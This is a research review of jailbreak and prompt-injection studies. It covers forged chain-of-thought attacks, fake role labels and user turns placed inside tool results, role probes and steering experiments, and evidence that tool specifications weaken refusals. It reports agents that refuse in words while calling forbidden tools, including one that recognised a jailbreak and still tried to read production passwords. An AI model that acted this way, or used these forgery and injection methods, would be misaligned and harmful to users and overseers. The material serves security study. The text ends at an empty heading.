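The rewriting may have made the text less persuasive. The justifications were absurd, so they are unlikely to have persuaded through the quality of their argument, but a confident tone and repeated assertions can also persuade. The rewriting instruction was to reduce repetition, unusual syntax and unusual terminology. But repetition alone seems to have a modest effect. Roe and colleagues pasted imitation reasoning into chat messages to gpt-oss-20b and found that about a thousand copies raised the success rate by only 13% over a single copy. The result for "The user" is also hard to explain by persuasion, because replacing that phrase with "The request" leaves the argument, the tone and nearly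 all of the repetition unchanged.

The models may have believed the false policy, but this would explain only a little of the forgeries' success. Users can't normally see a model's full safety policy, so a message that quotes one might sound informative. However, the rewritten forgeries made the same false claim and succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 0–4% for plain requests.

The clipped style may also work just because it is unusual, which is harder to rule out. Safety training might cover harmful requests in normal prose better than requests surrounded by terse fragments, no matter who seems to have written the fragments. A good control would be an equally terse passage in a different style, such as a telegram or an unrelated model's reasoning, but none of the ablations includes one.

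Even if the forged text works because it resembles the model's reasoning, the model may not be mistaking it for its own. It may have learned that a helpful answer usually follows text in this style that concludes a request is allowed, and simply continue the pattern. Success rates would be the same under either explanation, so Ye and colleagues also measured which role the models internally assign to the forged text.

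### Earlier attacks through fabricated reasoning

*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was already using fake reasoning against models in early 2025. The researchers wrote 50 dangerous requests framed as material for professional training. They asked OpenAI's o1 a harmless version of each request and collected the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. They then adapted that reasoning to the dangerous request and placed it before and after the request. In plain chat, this raised the success rate from 0.8% to 94.6% on o1 and from 1.2% to 97.6% on o1-pro. Reasoning adapted from o1 also worked on o3-mini, raising the rate from 8.4% to 98.0%.

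The fake reasoning takes a different form from that in CoT Forgery. Kuo and colleagues first tried the same approach as CoT Forgery, a false conclusion that the request complied with policy, but o1 kept refusing. The attack worked only when they left out whether the request was allowed and imitated the later steps, in which the model plans its answer as if it had already decided to help.

False permission failed on o1 but worked on o4-mini a few months later. Either the model or the imitation could explain this, since both differed. ChatGPT displayed o1's reasoning as tidy summaries under short headings, so Kuo and colleagues were copying the summaries, while Ye and colleagues had samples of the raw reasoning. If style matters, false permission written in the wrong style should be less effective.

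A later result fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues recreated H-CoT with another language model and tried it on gpt-oss-20b, whose raw reasoning looks nothing like those summaries. It succeeded on only 5.8% of StrongREJECT requests. This suggests that fake reasoning alone isn't enough, but the evidence is weak because their version may differ from the original in other ways and gpt-oss-20b may be harder to attack.

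*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar name but describes a different attack. The attack pads a harmful request with long, harmless puzzle reasoning instead of forging a decision to comply.

### Other tests and newer models

Two other groups have used fake reasoning against gpt-oss-20b in chat messages. Neither repeated the experiment of Ye and colleagues exactly.

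Roe and colleagues reached a success rate of about 85%, but they allowed retries across the eight wordings of each request in their set. With eight independent tries, a success rate of 21% per try would be enough to reach 85% overall. They also put special tokens around the imitation reasoning, so their result reflects fake role tags as well as style. Still, the model's real reasoning referred to policy in about 75% of refusals but only about 30% of successful attacks, and it sometimes included an invented policy that allowed the request.

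Chen and colleagues tested whether fake reasoning still works without role tags. One attack put fake role tags around a short statement that the request was allowed. Its success rate fell to almost zero when they stripped out the tags, as chat software normally would, although a version designed to work without tags recovered to 38–50%. Another attack used a detailed plan for answering the specific request as its fake reasoning, and it still succeeded 85.3% of the time without the tags. So fake reasoning can work on gpt-oss-20b as plain text, which is all a user can send through a chat window.

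The short statement did much worse on some other models. On Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, it succeeded on less than 2% of StrongREJECT requests, even with the tags. The detailed plan produced far more harmful answers on that model, perhaps because it gives the model material to continue as well as permission to answer.

These high success rates are all for models released in 2025 or earlier. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Opus 4.8, and average harm scores ranged from 14 out of 100 on Claude Opus 4.8 to 42 on GPT-5.4 nano. They tested these models with both the detailed plan and a rewording trick that contains no fake reasoning, so the scores don't show how much the fake reasoning contributed.

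In June 2026, Ye and colleagues wrote that the leading closed models can mostly resist CoT Forgery, but gave no success rates. They think these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, but still don't reliably use the role tags to identify its source. If so, a closer imitation might still work, and the models might sometimes discount their own reasoning.

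## What the model internally takes the source of a text to be

Ye and colleagues built a role probe to test whether models mistake forged reasoning for their own. The probe is a classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate which role each token belongs to. Their theory of role confusion predicts that a model will internally represent text with the right cues, mainly style, as the role the text imitates, and will give it that role's authority.

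A model may rely on such cues even though the role tags already give the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) points out that even a two-layer network could identify the source by looking back to the last genuine special token and reading the role name after it. But other methods work almost as well on ordinary training data. Short instructions usually come from users and JSON usually comes from tools, so a model that guesses from content makes few mistakes until someone writes text whose content and tag disagree. Unless training includes such text, it does little to favor the secure method of reading the tags.

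### How a role probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an activation, a long list of numbers encoding what the model has computed so far about that token in its context. Ye and colleagues train a probe on these activations in five steps:

1. They take 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long.
2. They make five copies of each passage and wrap each copy in the tags of a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.
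3. They run all the copies through the model and record the activation of every token at a given layer, usually a middle one, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. They train a linear classifier to predict, from a token's activation alone, which tags surrounded it.
5. They apply the classifier to new text and read off a probability for each role at each token.

The classifier is a multinomial logistic regression:

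$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

$h_t$ is the activation of token $t$, and $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the weights the classifier learns for role $r$. Ye and colleagues define a token's CoTness as the probability that the classifier assigns to the reasoning role, and they define Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness in the same way.

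All five copies contain the same words, so the probe can only use the differences that the tags make in the activations. Ordinary conversations would be useless as training data because tags and style go together in them. Text in user tags looks like questions, and text in reasoning tags sounds like analysis. A probe trained on conversations could score perfectly on them just by recognizing questions. A high score for a fake user command would then show only that the command was phrased like user text.

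Position could similarly mislead the probe, since a reasoning model's answer comes after its reasoning. Ye and colleagues added random filler so that position did not indicate the role. They accepted a probe only if it could identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, which it had never seen in training.

### Style against tags

The first test used one plain chat with gpt-oss-20b, in which a beginner asks two questions about growing tomatoes. Ye and colleagues ran the text through the model with its correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside a single pair of user tags. These are the average probabilities that the probe gave to each text's original role:

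| | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-style text (CoTness) | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Answer-style text (Assistantness) | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User-style text (Userness) | 74% | 75% | 82% |

Inside the user tags, the reasoning-style text had a Userness of only 2%. The probe had learned only to detect the effect of tags, yet it responded to style when the tags were missing or wrong. Ye and colleagues conclude that the tags and the style both activate a single internal feature of the model for "this is my reasoning".

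A footnote weakens this claim to one of overlapping linear projections, since two separate features could both push an activation across the same boundary. The percentages also shouldn't be read as degrees of belief, because the classifier learned its scale on web pages, not on conversations.

The second test covered four open-weight models and 200 conversations that began with real users' messages. Each model wrote its own replies so that they would be in its own style. Ye and colleagues then imitated a user-style command hidden in a tool result by wrapping each conversation in tool tags, without running an agent.

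| User-style text | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. They affected assistant-style text even less, which had an Assistantness of 85–98% inside tool tags.

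The four-model results cover user and assistant text but not reasoning. In their online write-up, Ye and colleagues say that a linear probe could clearly separate user from assistant text in every model they tried, but that clear separation was less common for reasoning. They also say that gpt-oss-20b is unusually good at separating all the roles. The finding most relevant to CoT Forgery, that reasoning style outweighs the tags, therefore comes from a model on which the method works especially well.

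For the system role, position matters more than style. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input had a Systemness of nearly 100%, while a genuine system message inserted 100 tokens in had about 5%. A system message late in a long chat would therefore have little Systemness, whether it was fake or genuine.

### Simply stating the source

A writer can also state where a text comes from. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b working as an agent, again with a web page that hid a command to upload secrets. They wrapped the same command in 212 different templates. Of these, 73 stated the source in plain words, 42 used message headers from other models' chat formats, 67 used small variations on such headers, and 30 were controls that gave no source.

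In the "heron" example, one template would introduce the command asking for the code word with "this is from the user", and another would label the same command as tool output. Ye and colleagues measured the Userness of only the command, not the template around it. The label can still affect this score because each token's activation depends on the text before it. Writing "User:" before the command moved the command's activations in the same direction as real user tags do.

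Templates that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% for Userness. The five lowest-scoring templates included one that put the command inside a JSON tool call, one that labelled it as a tool's message in a chat history, and one that placed it between markers for tool results. Ye and colleagues report that less explicit cues, such as opening with "Great job!", can also make a command register as more user-like and succeed more often.

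### Probe scores and attack success

Ye and colleagues then tested whether the probe's scores predict which attacks work. In plain chat with gpt-oss-20b, they tried each of the 313 harmful requests from the previous section twice, once with reasoning-style text and once with the rewrite in ordinary prose. They grouped the 626 attempts by the CoTness of the fake reasoning. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-CoTness group to 90% in the highest. The reasoning-style forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, and the rewrites averaged 29%.

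This evidence is weaker than it looks. The original forgeries succeeded far more often than the rewrites, so a probe that could only tell the two styles apart would produce most of the same range. Comparing forgeries in the same style is more informative. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, repeated the experiments on gpt-oss-20b and got the same main results, but found that the probe lost most of its ability to predict success when style was held fixed.

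Removing single features of the style lowers success and CoTness together. Replacing only the pronouns barely reduced success, and CoTness fell only from 79% to 75%. Turning the clipped syntax into full sentences cut success by more than half, and CoTness fell to 42%. This is only partial evidence, because each edit also changes the style.

The agent experiment is better designed because the command is always the same. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts, each combining one of the 212 templates with one of ten Wikipedia pages. Success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. They also fitted a regression to separate the effect of Userness from that of the stated role:

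$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success and $U$ is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1. $D_{\text{user}}$ and $D_{\text{tool}}$ equal 1 if the template names the user or a tool as the source, and 0 otherwise. Among templates that name the same source, an increase of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, which would raise a 20% success rate to about 31%. The probe therefore captures variation in success that the label alone doesn't explain.

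### Whether role confusion causes compliance

A probe's score can predict success without measuring its cause. Mogford compares the probe to a thermometer, which can show who is ill even though cooling it cures nobody. Testing for a cause means changing what the model internally takes the source of the text to be, while keeping the text the same, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

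Mogford tried this in two ways, using 16 harmful questions in plain chat. The first was steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations as it runs. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed CoTness but had little effect on the attack success rate. As a control, Mogford also steered along the difference between successful and refused attacks. That should have changed compliance if anything could, but it barely did, so the steering was too weak to settle the question.

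The second was patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Replacing the activations of a successful forgery with those of its ordinary-prose version cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford also found that about 95% of the internal difference between the two versions lay outside the directions the probe uses. This suggests the probe may not capture what matters, but Mogford considers the question open.

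Charles Ye, replying online as charlescye, agreed that the probe's directions are downstream measurements, not the cause, and said that the team's early steering results had not held up. Ye instead argues for causation from the agent experiment, borrowing the method of instrumental variables from economics. The template changes the role the model assigns to the command, and compliance changes with it, while the command itself stays the same. A hidden third factor would have to respond to both real tags and fake labels and also drive compliance. Ye argues that any realistic factor of this kind would be the role itself or part of it.

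This argument works only if the templates affect compliance solely through the perceived role. But a label such as "User:" might also, for example, make the command stand out from the article around it. A factor such as "this is an instruction to carry out" would also meet all three of Ye's conditions. Ye could count that as part of the role, but it is narrower than mistaking who wrote the text, since a model could mark a sentence as an instruction without representing its author.

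A later steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b gave a much clearer result. It again used a working agent and a web page with a hidden command. The steering direction was the average difference between the activations of the same command under a user label and under a tool label. Adding this direction to the command under the tool label raised the command's success rate from almost zero to nearly 80%. Steering the command under the user label towards the tool label lowered the rate to almost zero. Each steering strength had 50 runs. This is good evidence that the internal change produced by a label is enough to change behaviour, even when the text stays the same. But the direction includes everything the label changes, so it could still reflect prominence as well as role.

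The result may not hold for other models. *CounterSteer* (2026), which develops a steering-based defence, also found that steering along a user-role direction changed how often injected commands succeeded on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen3-30B, this steering had no effect at a matched strength, although steering along a different direction derived from the model's behaviour did work.

*CounterSteer* also found that injected text can succeed even when the model doesn't represent it as mostly user text. In 96% of samples, gpt-oss-20b represented the injected text as more tool-like than the legitimate record beside it. Still, successful attacks had higher Userness than blocked ones at all twelve layers compared. A partial shift towards the user role may therefore be enough for an attack to succeed, or Userness may only correlate with some other cause.

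The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether a command in a user message is meant to be carried out or only processed as data, as when the user asks for a summary of it. On Qwen-2.5-7B, they could read this distinction from activations at earlier layers than those where edits along the same direction had much effect. Edits at layers 8 to 16 never changed which of two tools the model named, while edits at layers 18 to 22 changed its choice 82–98% of the time. An edit that fails at one layer therefore doesn't prove that the role has no influence.

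Their experiment doesn't isolate role either. The edits swapped part of the activation between a request for the weather and a request for a calculation, both genuine instructions. A direction that represented only whether text is an instruction or data should not have separated them, so this one probably also carries information about what the model will do.

### Newer models and other cues

Ye and colleagues probed only four open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Their method also assumes that each role corresponds to a direction in the activations. They defend this assumption on the grounds that tags, style and stated sources all move the activations the same way, and that the scores predict attack success. If a model represents a role in a more complicated way, a linear probe could miss it, so a low score wouldn't show that the model had identified the source correctly.

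*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) applied a version of the probe to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, in plain chat, with a task and an untrusted document in the same user message. They measured the document's Systemness and used AUROC to test how well it separated attacks from harmless documents. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless document, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

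| AUROC | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe (Systemness) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention to the untrusted text | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Successful attacks registered as more system-like than failed ones, but the gap was small on Gemma. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved from the user's task to the untrusted text distinguished the two groups better on both models. The wording of the attacks may also have affected the results. Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 were adapted versions with an added line presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. Such a line could raise both Systemness and compliance without one causing the other.

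Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, so Edelman and colleagues gave models conversations with misleading cues and asked them who had sent a particular passage. Some conversations had misleading content but no turn markers, and others had misleading markers around random text. Both kinds often fooled all the models, but some models relied more on content and others more on structure. This contradicts the idea that style always dominates, but it supports the broader claim that models identify roles from cues that can be faked.

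Edelman and colleagues got strong results on recent models by combining both cues. They put a complete fake user turn inside a tool result and gave it to working agents in AgentDojo, the benchmark from the section on fake turns. As a control, they had the real user ask for the same malicious tasks, which shows how often the model refuses them even when the request does come from the user.

| Malicious tasks carried out | Asked by the real user | Asked in a fake user turn |
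|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

On three of these four models, the fake turn worked about as well as a real request. The test let the attacker put any characters into the tool result, but some software would remove imitation markers. Someone typing into an ordinary chat would gain nothing from this or other fake user turns.

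### What the theory predicts for typed tool transcripts

If content and style outweigh the tags, a model should treat a tool result typed into a chat message as tool text, even though it is inside user tags. This would be role confusion, but it should make the attack less likely to succeed, because models are trained not to follow instructions from tools. In the 212-template experiment, formats resembling tool calls and results were among the lowest in Userness, and naming a tool as the source lowered the chance of success even at the same Userness. Consistent with this, Syed and Yasaei found that models follow instructions less often when they appear in tool results than when they appear in user messages.

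Other parts of a transcript could help the attacker. The assistant normally writes tool calls, so the model might take a typed call as its own output and as a sign that it had already decided to act. Agent transcripts also often include reasoning between calls, and the evidence of an effect is strongest for fake reasoning. The theory therefore predicts that a typed transcript will weaken refusals mainly when it includes text that sounds like the model's own reasoning or decisions. A bare tool result containing an order should have little or no effect, although the model might still believe false facts in it.

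None of the published probe experiments tested tool-style text inside a user message. The tomato conversation had no tool calls or results. The four-model test put user and assistant text inside tool tags. The 212 templates were all inside genuine tool results. Gupta and Tembey put untrusted documents in user messages, but did not format them as tool transcripts. It is therefore unknown whether tool-style text overrides a user tag as strongly as reasoning-style text does on gpt-oss-20b.

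The missing experiment would be simple on an open model. Researchers could paste real tool calls and results into a user message, with no tools described, and measure Toolness and Assistantness for each part. They could compare these scores with scores for the same information in ordinary prose, then add requests that the model normally refuses. If the pasted tool results registered as tool text but refusals stayed the same, the model would be confusing roles without helping the attacker. If refusals weakened while the transcript still registered as user text, the cause would probably be something other than role confusion, such as the extra context or the fictional framing.

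## Why refusal weakens when a prompt describes tools

The format of an agent's prompt could also weaken refusals by itself. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Beyond Text* that developers train and test refusals mostly on written replies. Models also learn to answer a tool specification with a tool call. When a harmful request appears next to a specification, the habit of calling tools may override the refusal, even if the model correctly identifies the user as the author of the request.

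If role confusion explains the weaker refusals, a bare tool result in a typed transcript should do little for an attacker. If the format itself weakens refusals, tool-style JSON could help no matter whose words it seems to contain.

### Early comparisons of chatbots and agents

Researchers observed that agents refuse less often, but at first they could not explain why. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that control a web browser. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time when it ran as a browser agent, without any jailbreak. After people reworded the tasks, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 and an agent running o1-preview attempted 63. The chat and browser tasks were not identical, however. A chat task might ask for a draft email,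 while the browser version told the agent to write it in Gmail.

*Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) found a similar gap with 28 harmful tasks, such as bribing an official. Llama 3.1 70B refused all 28 in plain chat. As a working agent with email, web search and a simulated cryptocurrency wallet, it completed 18 and refused 7. Again the requests differed, because the chat version asked for advice and the agent version told the model to act.

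Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, tried to find the cause by adding the parts of a web agent to GPT-4o step by step. They ran ten harmful requests three times each. In plain chat, the model refused all 30 times. As a full web agent, it refused outright 16 times and went along with the request 14 times, completing the harmful task in 10 of those runs. The often-quoted compliance rates of 0% and 46.6% come from these results.

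When Chiang and colleagues copied the user's goal into the system prompt, as the agent software did, outright refusals fell from 30 to 28, which could easily be chance. Refusals fell to 22 when they also listed the available browser actions and had the model choose them step by step. The list of actions had no effect unless the goal was also in the system prompt. Adding the event history, a running record of earlier actions and web pages, lowered refusals to 16.

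Chiang and colleagues didn't give GPT-4o a browser in these tests until they added the event history, so the earlier steps apply to chat-only models. In 8 of 30 runs, a model that could only write text produced a harmful plan after reading agent-style instructions. This is some of the most direct evidence that agent formatting can weaken written refusals. But it comes from ten requests and a 2024 model, and the instructions were in the system prompt, which someone using a chat window doesn't control.

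In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) found no sign that longer prompts also weaken refusals by distracting the model. They attacked gpt-oss-20b at 29 points during the run of a sales-analysis agent, with prompts of 2,000 to 5,500 tokens, and found no linear relationship between prompt length and attack success. Attacks succeeded 46% of the time where the context ended in a tool call and 37% of the time elsewhere.

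Wicaksono and colleagues also report that some requests succeeded only with the agent. They chose 15 requests that had failed on the model alone in four rounds of automated attack, then ran up to five rounds against the agent at each of the 29 points. They did not attack the model alone again, so some of the successes may come from the extra attempts.

### Refusing in words while calling the tool

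*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs. Every run gave the model mock tools that returned data, and the study looked for runs in which the model called a forbidden tool but still refused in its final message. Later papers cite the study as a comparison between chat and tool use, but it had no chat-only runs.

With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs, but it had called a forbidden tool in 211 of them (79%). The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. A system prompt with safety instructions made this mismatch between words and actions less common, but 219 cases remained across the six models.

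Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look. The final message comes after the tool calls, so a model might fetch the data, see that it is private and then decline to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira count the call itself as the violation, which is reasonable for a real agent but less relevant to a chat-only model.

They propose that models choose tool calls and write text through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the text. Some of their transcripts suggest that a model may also attempt a forbidden tool call because it expects other software to block it. It can't expect that in a chat reply, because the user will read whatever it writes. In one transcript, Claude recognized an attempted jailbreak, reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and tried to read four production passwords. A keyword search put 222 of Claude's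 254 unsafe runs in the same broad category, where the model recognizes a risk and then acts anyway.

### Conditioned divergence

Gupta and colleagues compared chat and tool use with a benchmark of 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request comes in three versions: plain chat, chat with tool descriptions, and chat with tool descriptions plus pressure or jailbreak-style framing. The models wrote tool calls, but no software executed them. Fixed rules marked a call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or left out a required approval.

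Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of the requests a model refuses in plain chat that lead to an unsafe tool call when the prompt describes tools:

$$\Delta_m = \frac{|\{t \in T_R : \mathrm{unsafe}_m(t)\}|}{|T_R|}$$

Here $T_R$ is the set of requests that the model refused in plain chat, and $m$ is the version of the prompt that describes tools. Qwen3-14B, for example, received 384 harmful requests in plain chat and refused 75.3% of them, or about 289. When the matching prompt described tools, the model made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, so the model's conditioned divergence was 150/289, or 51.9%.

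| | Refused in plain chat (%) | Conditioned divergence (%) | Conditioned divergence under pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 65.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

A refusal in chat was a weak predictor of what Qwen3-14B would do with tools. It made an unsafe call for about 59 of the roughly 95 requests it had not refused in chat (62%), compared with 52% of those it had refused. Llama 3.1 70B behaved more consistently between chat and tools, with corresponding rates of about 48% and 23%.

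A model can have a low divergence without judging requests well. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Much of its apparent safety therefore comes from rarely using tools.

The divergence may not come entirely from the tool descriptions. The prompts with tools usually name a tool and tell the model to use it, while the plain prompts don't mention tools, so the wording of the request changes along with the setting. Models' responses also vary from one run to the next. If a model refuses a borderline request three times out of four, it will sometimes refuse on the first try and comply on the second, even when the prompt is the same. Repeating the plain-chat run would show how much of the divergence comes from this variation.

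### Adding tools in stages

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of misuse tasks for agents. They kept the wording of each request the same and changed only the instructions and tools around it. In the first condition, a system prompt encouraged tool use, but the prompt described no tools. In the second, the prompt described the relevant tools but told the model to answer in ordinary language. In the third, the prompt described the tools and told the model to call them.

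| Refusal rate (%) | Plain chat | Agent-style system prompt, no tools | Tools described, told to answer in words | Told to call the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
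| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Describing tools in the prompt seems to affect refusal much more than telling the model that it is an agent. The tool descriptions lowered refusal in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points compared with plain chat, even though the prompt asked for an answer in words. The agent-style system prompt made little difference, and six of the eight models refused slightly more with it.

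However, the scoring also changed when tools were added to the prompt. In the two conditions without tools, another language model judged the written answers. In the conditions with tools, Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether the model had written a call to one of the relevant functions, so a harmful answer in prose with no tool call would not count as compliance. The middle columns of the table therefore don't show whether the models' written answers became less safe.

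The size of the drop also depends on the set-up. When told to call tools, Qwen3-8B refused 53.7% of the time in this experiment. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), another study using AgentHarm, found that it refused only 11.3% of the time as an agent without safeguards. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two results were much closer, at 9.6% and 5.0%.

### The refusal direction

To find out which part of an agent's prompt weakens refusal, Pan and colleagues measured a model's internal tendency to refuse. They used the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. If $\mu$ is the average for harmful requests and $\nu$ the average for harmless ones, the direction and its version of length one are:

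$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

A new request produces an activation $h$ at its last token, just before the model starts its reply. The refusal score measures how far that activation points along the refusal direction:

$$s = h^{\mathsf{T}}\hat{r}$$

In some models this direction affects behaviour as well as tracking it. Lermen and colleagues removed it from Llama 3.1 70B by changing each weight matrix $W$ that writes into the model's main stream of activations:

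$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}W$$

The agent refused or otherwise failed 10 of the 28 harmful tasks before the change and 2 afterwards. The method came from research on refusals in chat, so this result suggests that chat and agent refusals in Llama share at least part of their mechanism.

Pan and colleagues started with 400 harmful requests from a dataset of tool-use scenarios. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each one into a harmless request, changing as little as possible and keeping the same tools and scenario. They used 70% of the resulting pairs to find the refusal direction and the rest to test it.

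The summary metric is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random harmful request has a higher refusal score than a random harmless one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If describing tools in the prompt lowered every request's score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but the model might stop refusing altogether.

### Which part of the prompt weakens the signal

Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in plain chat and 3% of the same requests when Pan and colleagues added the full agent context. That context consisted of a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and the tool specifications. They added these parts one after another on three models, always using the refusal direction found in plain chat. To control for length, they padded the plain-chat prompt with harmless role descriptions until it was about as long as the full agent prompt.

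They then made two altered versions of the specifications. The first removed the JSON format but kept the meaning. A weather tool, for example, became one line with its name and arguments, followed by short notes on what each meant. The second kept the JSON structure but replaced the meaningful words with pronounceable nonsense.

| AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
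| Plain chat, padded to the same length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| JSON tool specifications also added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same specifications as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON specifications with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool specifications had the largest effect on every model. Pan and colleagues report an average AUROC drop of 0.136 from plain chat, but that includes the effects of the role description and the tool-use instructions. Compared with the previous step, the specifications lowered AUROC by about 0.10 on average, while the tool-use instructions lowered it by about 0.035. Prompt length explains little of the drop on Llama and Mistral, but padding alone lowered Qwen's AUROC by 0.034.

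Rewriting the tool specifications as plain text brought AUROC almost back to its level without them, and slightly above that level on Mistral. Replacing the words with nonsense but keeping the JSON barely raised AUROC on Llama and Mistral, and slightly lowered it on Qwen. So on these three models, the JSON format matters much more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to treat this format as a cue to act.

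They also found that rewriting the specifications in JSON moves the activations for harmful requests away from refusal. They took the average difference between the activations for the JSON and plain-text versions:

$$R_{\mathrm{harmful}} = \mathbb{E}\left[h_{\mathrm{JSON}}(x) - h_{\mathrm{text}}(x)\right]$$

On Llama 3.1 8B, this difference pointed partly against the refusal direction at every layer. For harmless requests, it did so only in the earlier layers.

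Pan and colleagues then left the prompt in JSON and subtracted this difference from the model's activations while it wrote its reply. At a moderate strength, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%, and 7.5% of outputs were unusable. Most of the prevented calls became real refusals rather than unusable outputs, which is good evidence that the internal change produced by the JSON format contributes to unsafe calls. At twice that strength, 77.5% of outputs were unusable.

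Pan and colleagues do not report a control in which they steered Llama with a random direction of the same size. In Mogford's experiments on role confusion, a random change reduced compliance just as much as the change under test.

### How a tool call begins

One explanation of why a model might call a tool when it would otherwise refuse is that it chooses between the two at the first token of its reply. In Qwen3, a tool call starts with a special marker and a refusal starts with ordinary words, so the model chooses between calling a tool and replying in text before it has written any part of a refusal.

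*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied whether Qwen3-8B starts its response with a tool call when given harmless coding requests. With the full agent prompt, the average probability of starting with a tool call was 85% for neutrally worded requests. It was close to zero without the instructions on how to format a call, and almost 100% with those instructions alone and no tool specification.

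The specification made the model more selective about when to call a tool. When the model was asked to discuss code, the probability of a tool call was 41% without the specification and 0.4% with it. This is evidence against the idea that a JSON specification pushes the model towards calling tools whatever the request. But Gong and colleagues used harmless requests, so a specification could still weaken the model's refusal signal for harmful ones.

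These results also help explain why the wording of Gupta and colleagues' prompts matters. Gong and colleagues selected pairs of requests in which changing one verb changed the model's choice, with "write" leading to a tool call and "discuss" to a text reply. An instruction to use a tool may therefore produce more calls than the matching chat request for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Restoring the refusal signal

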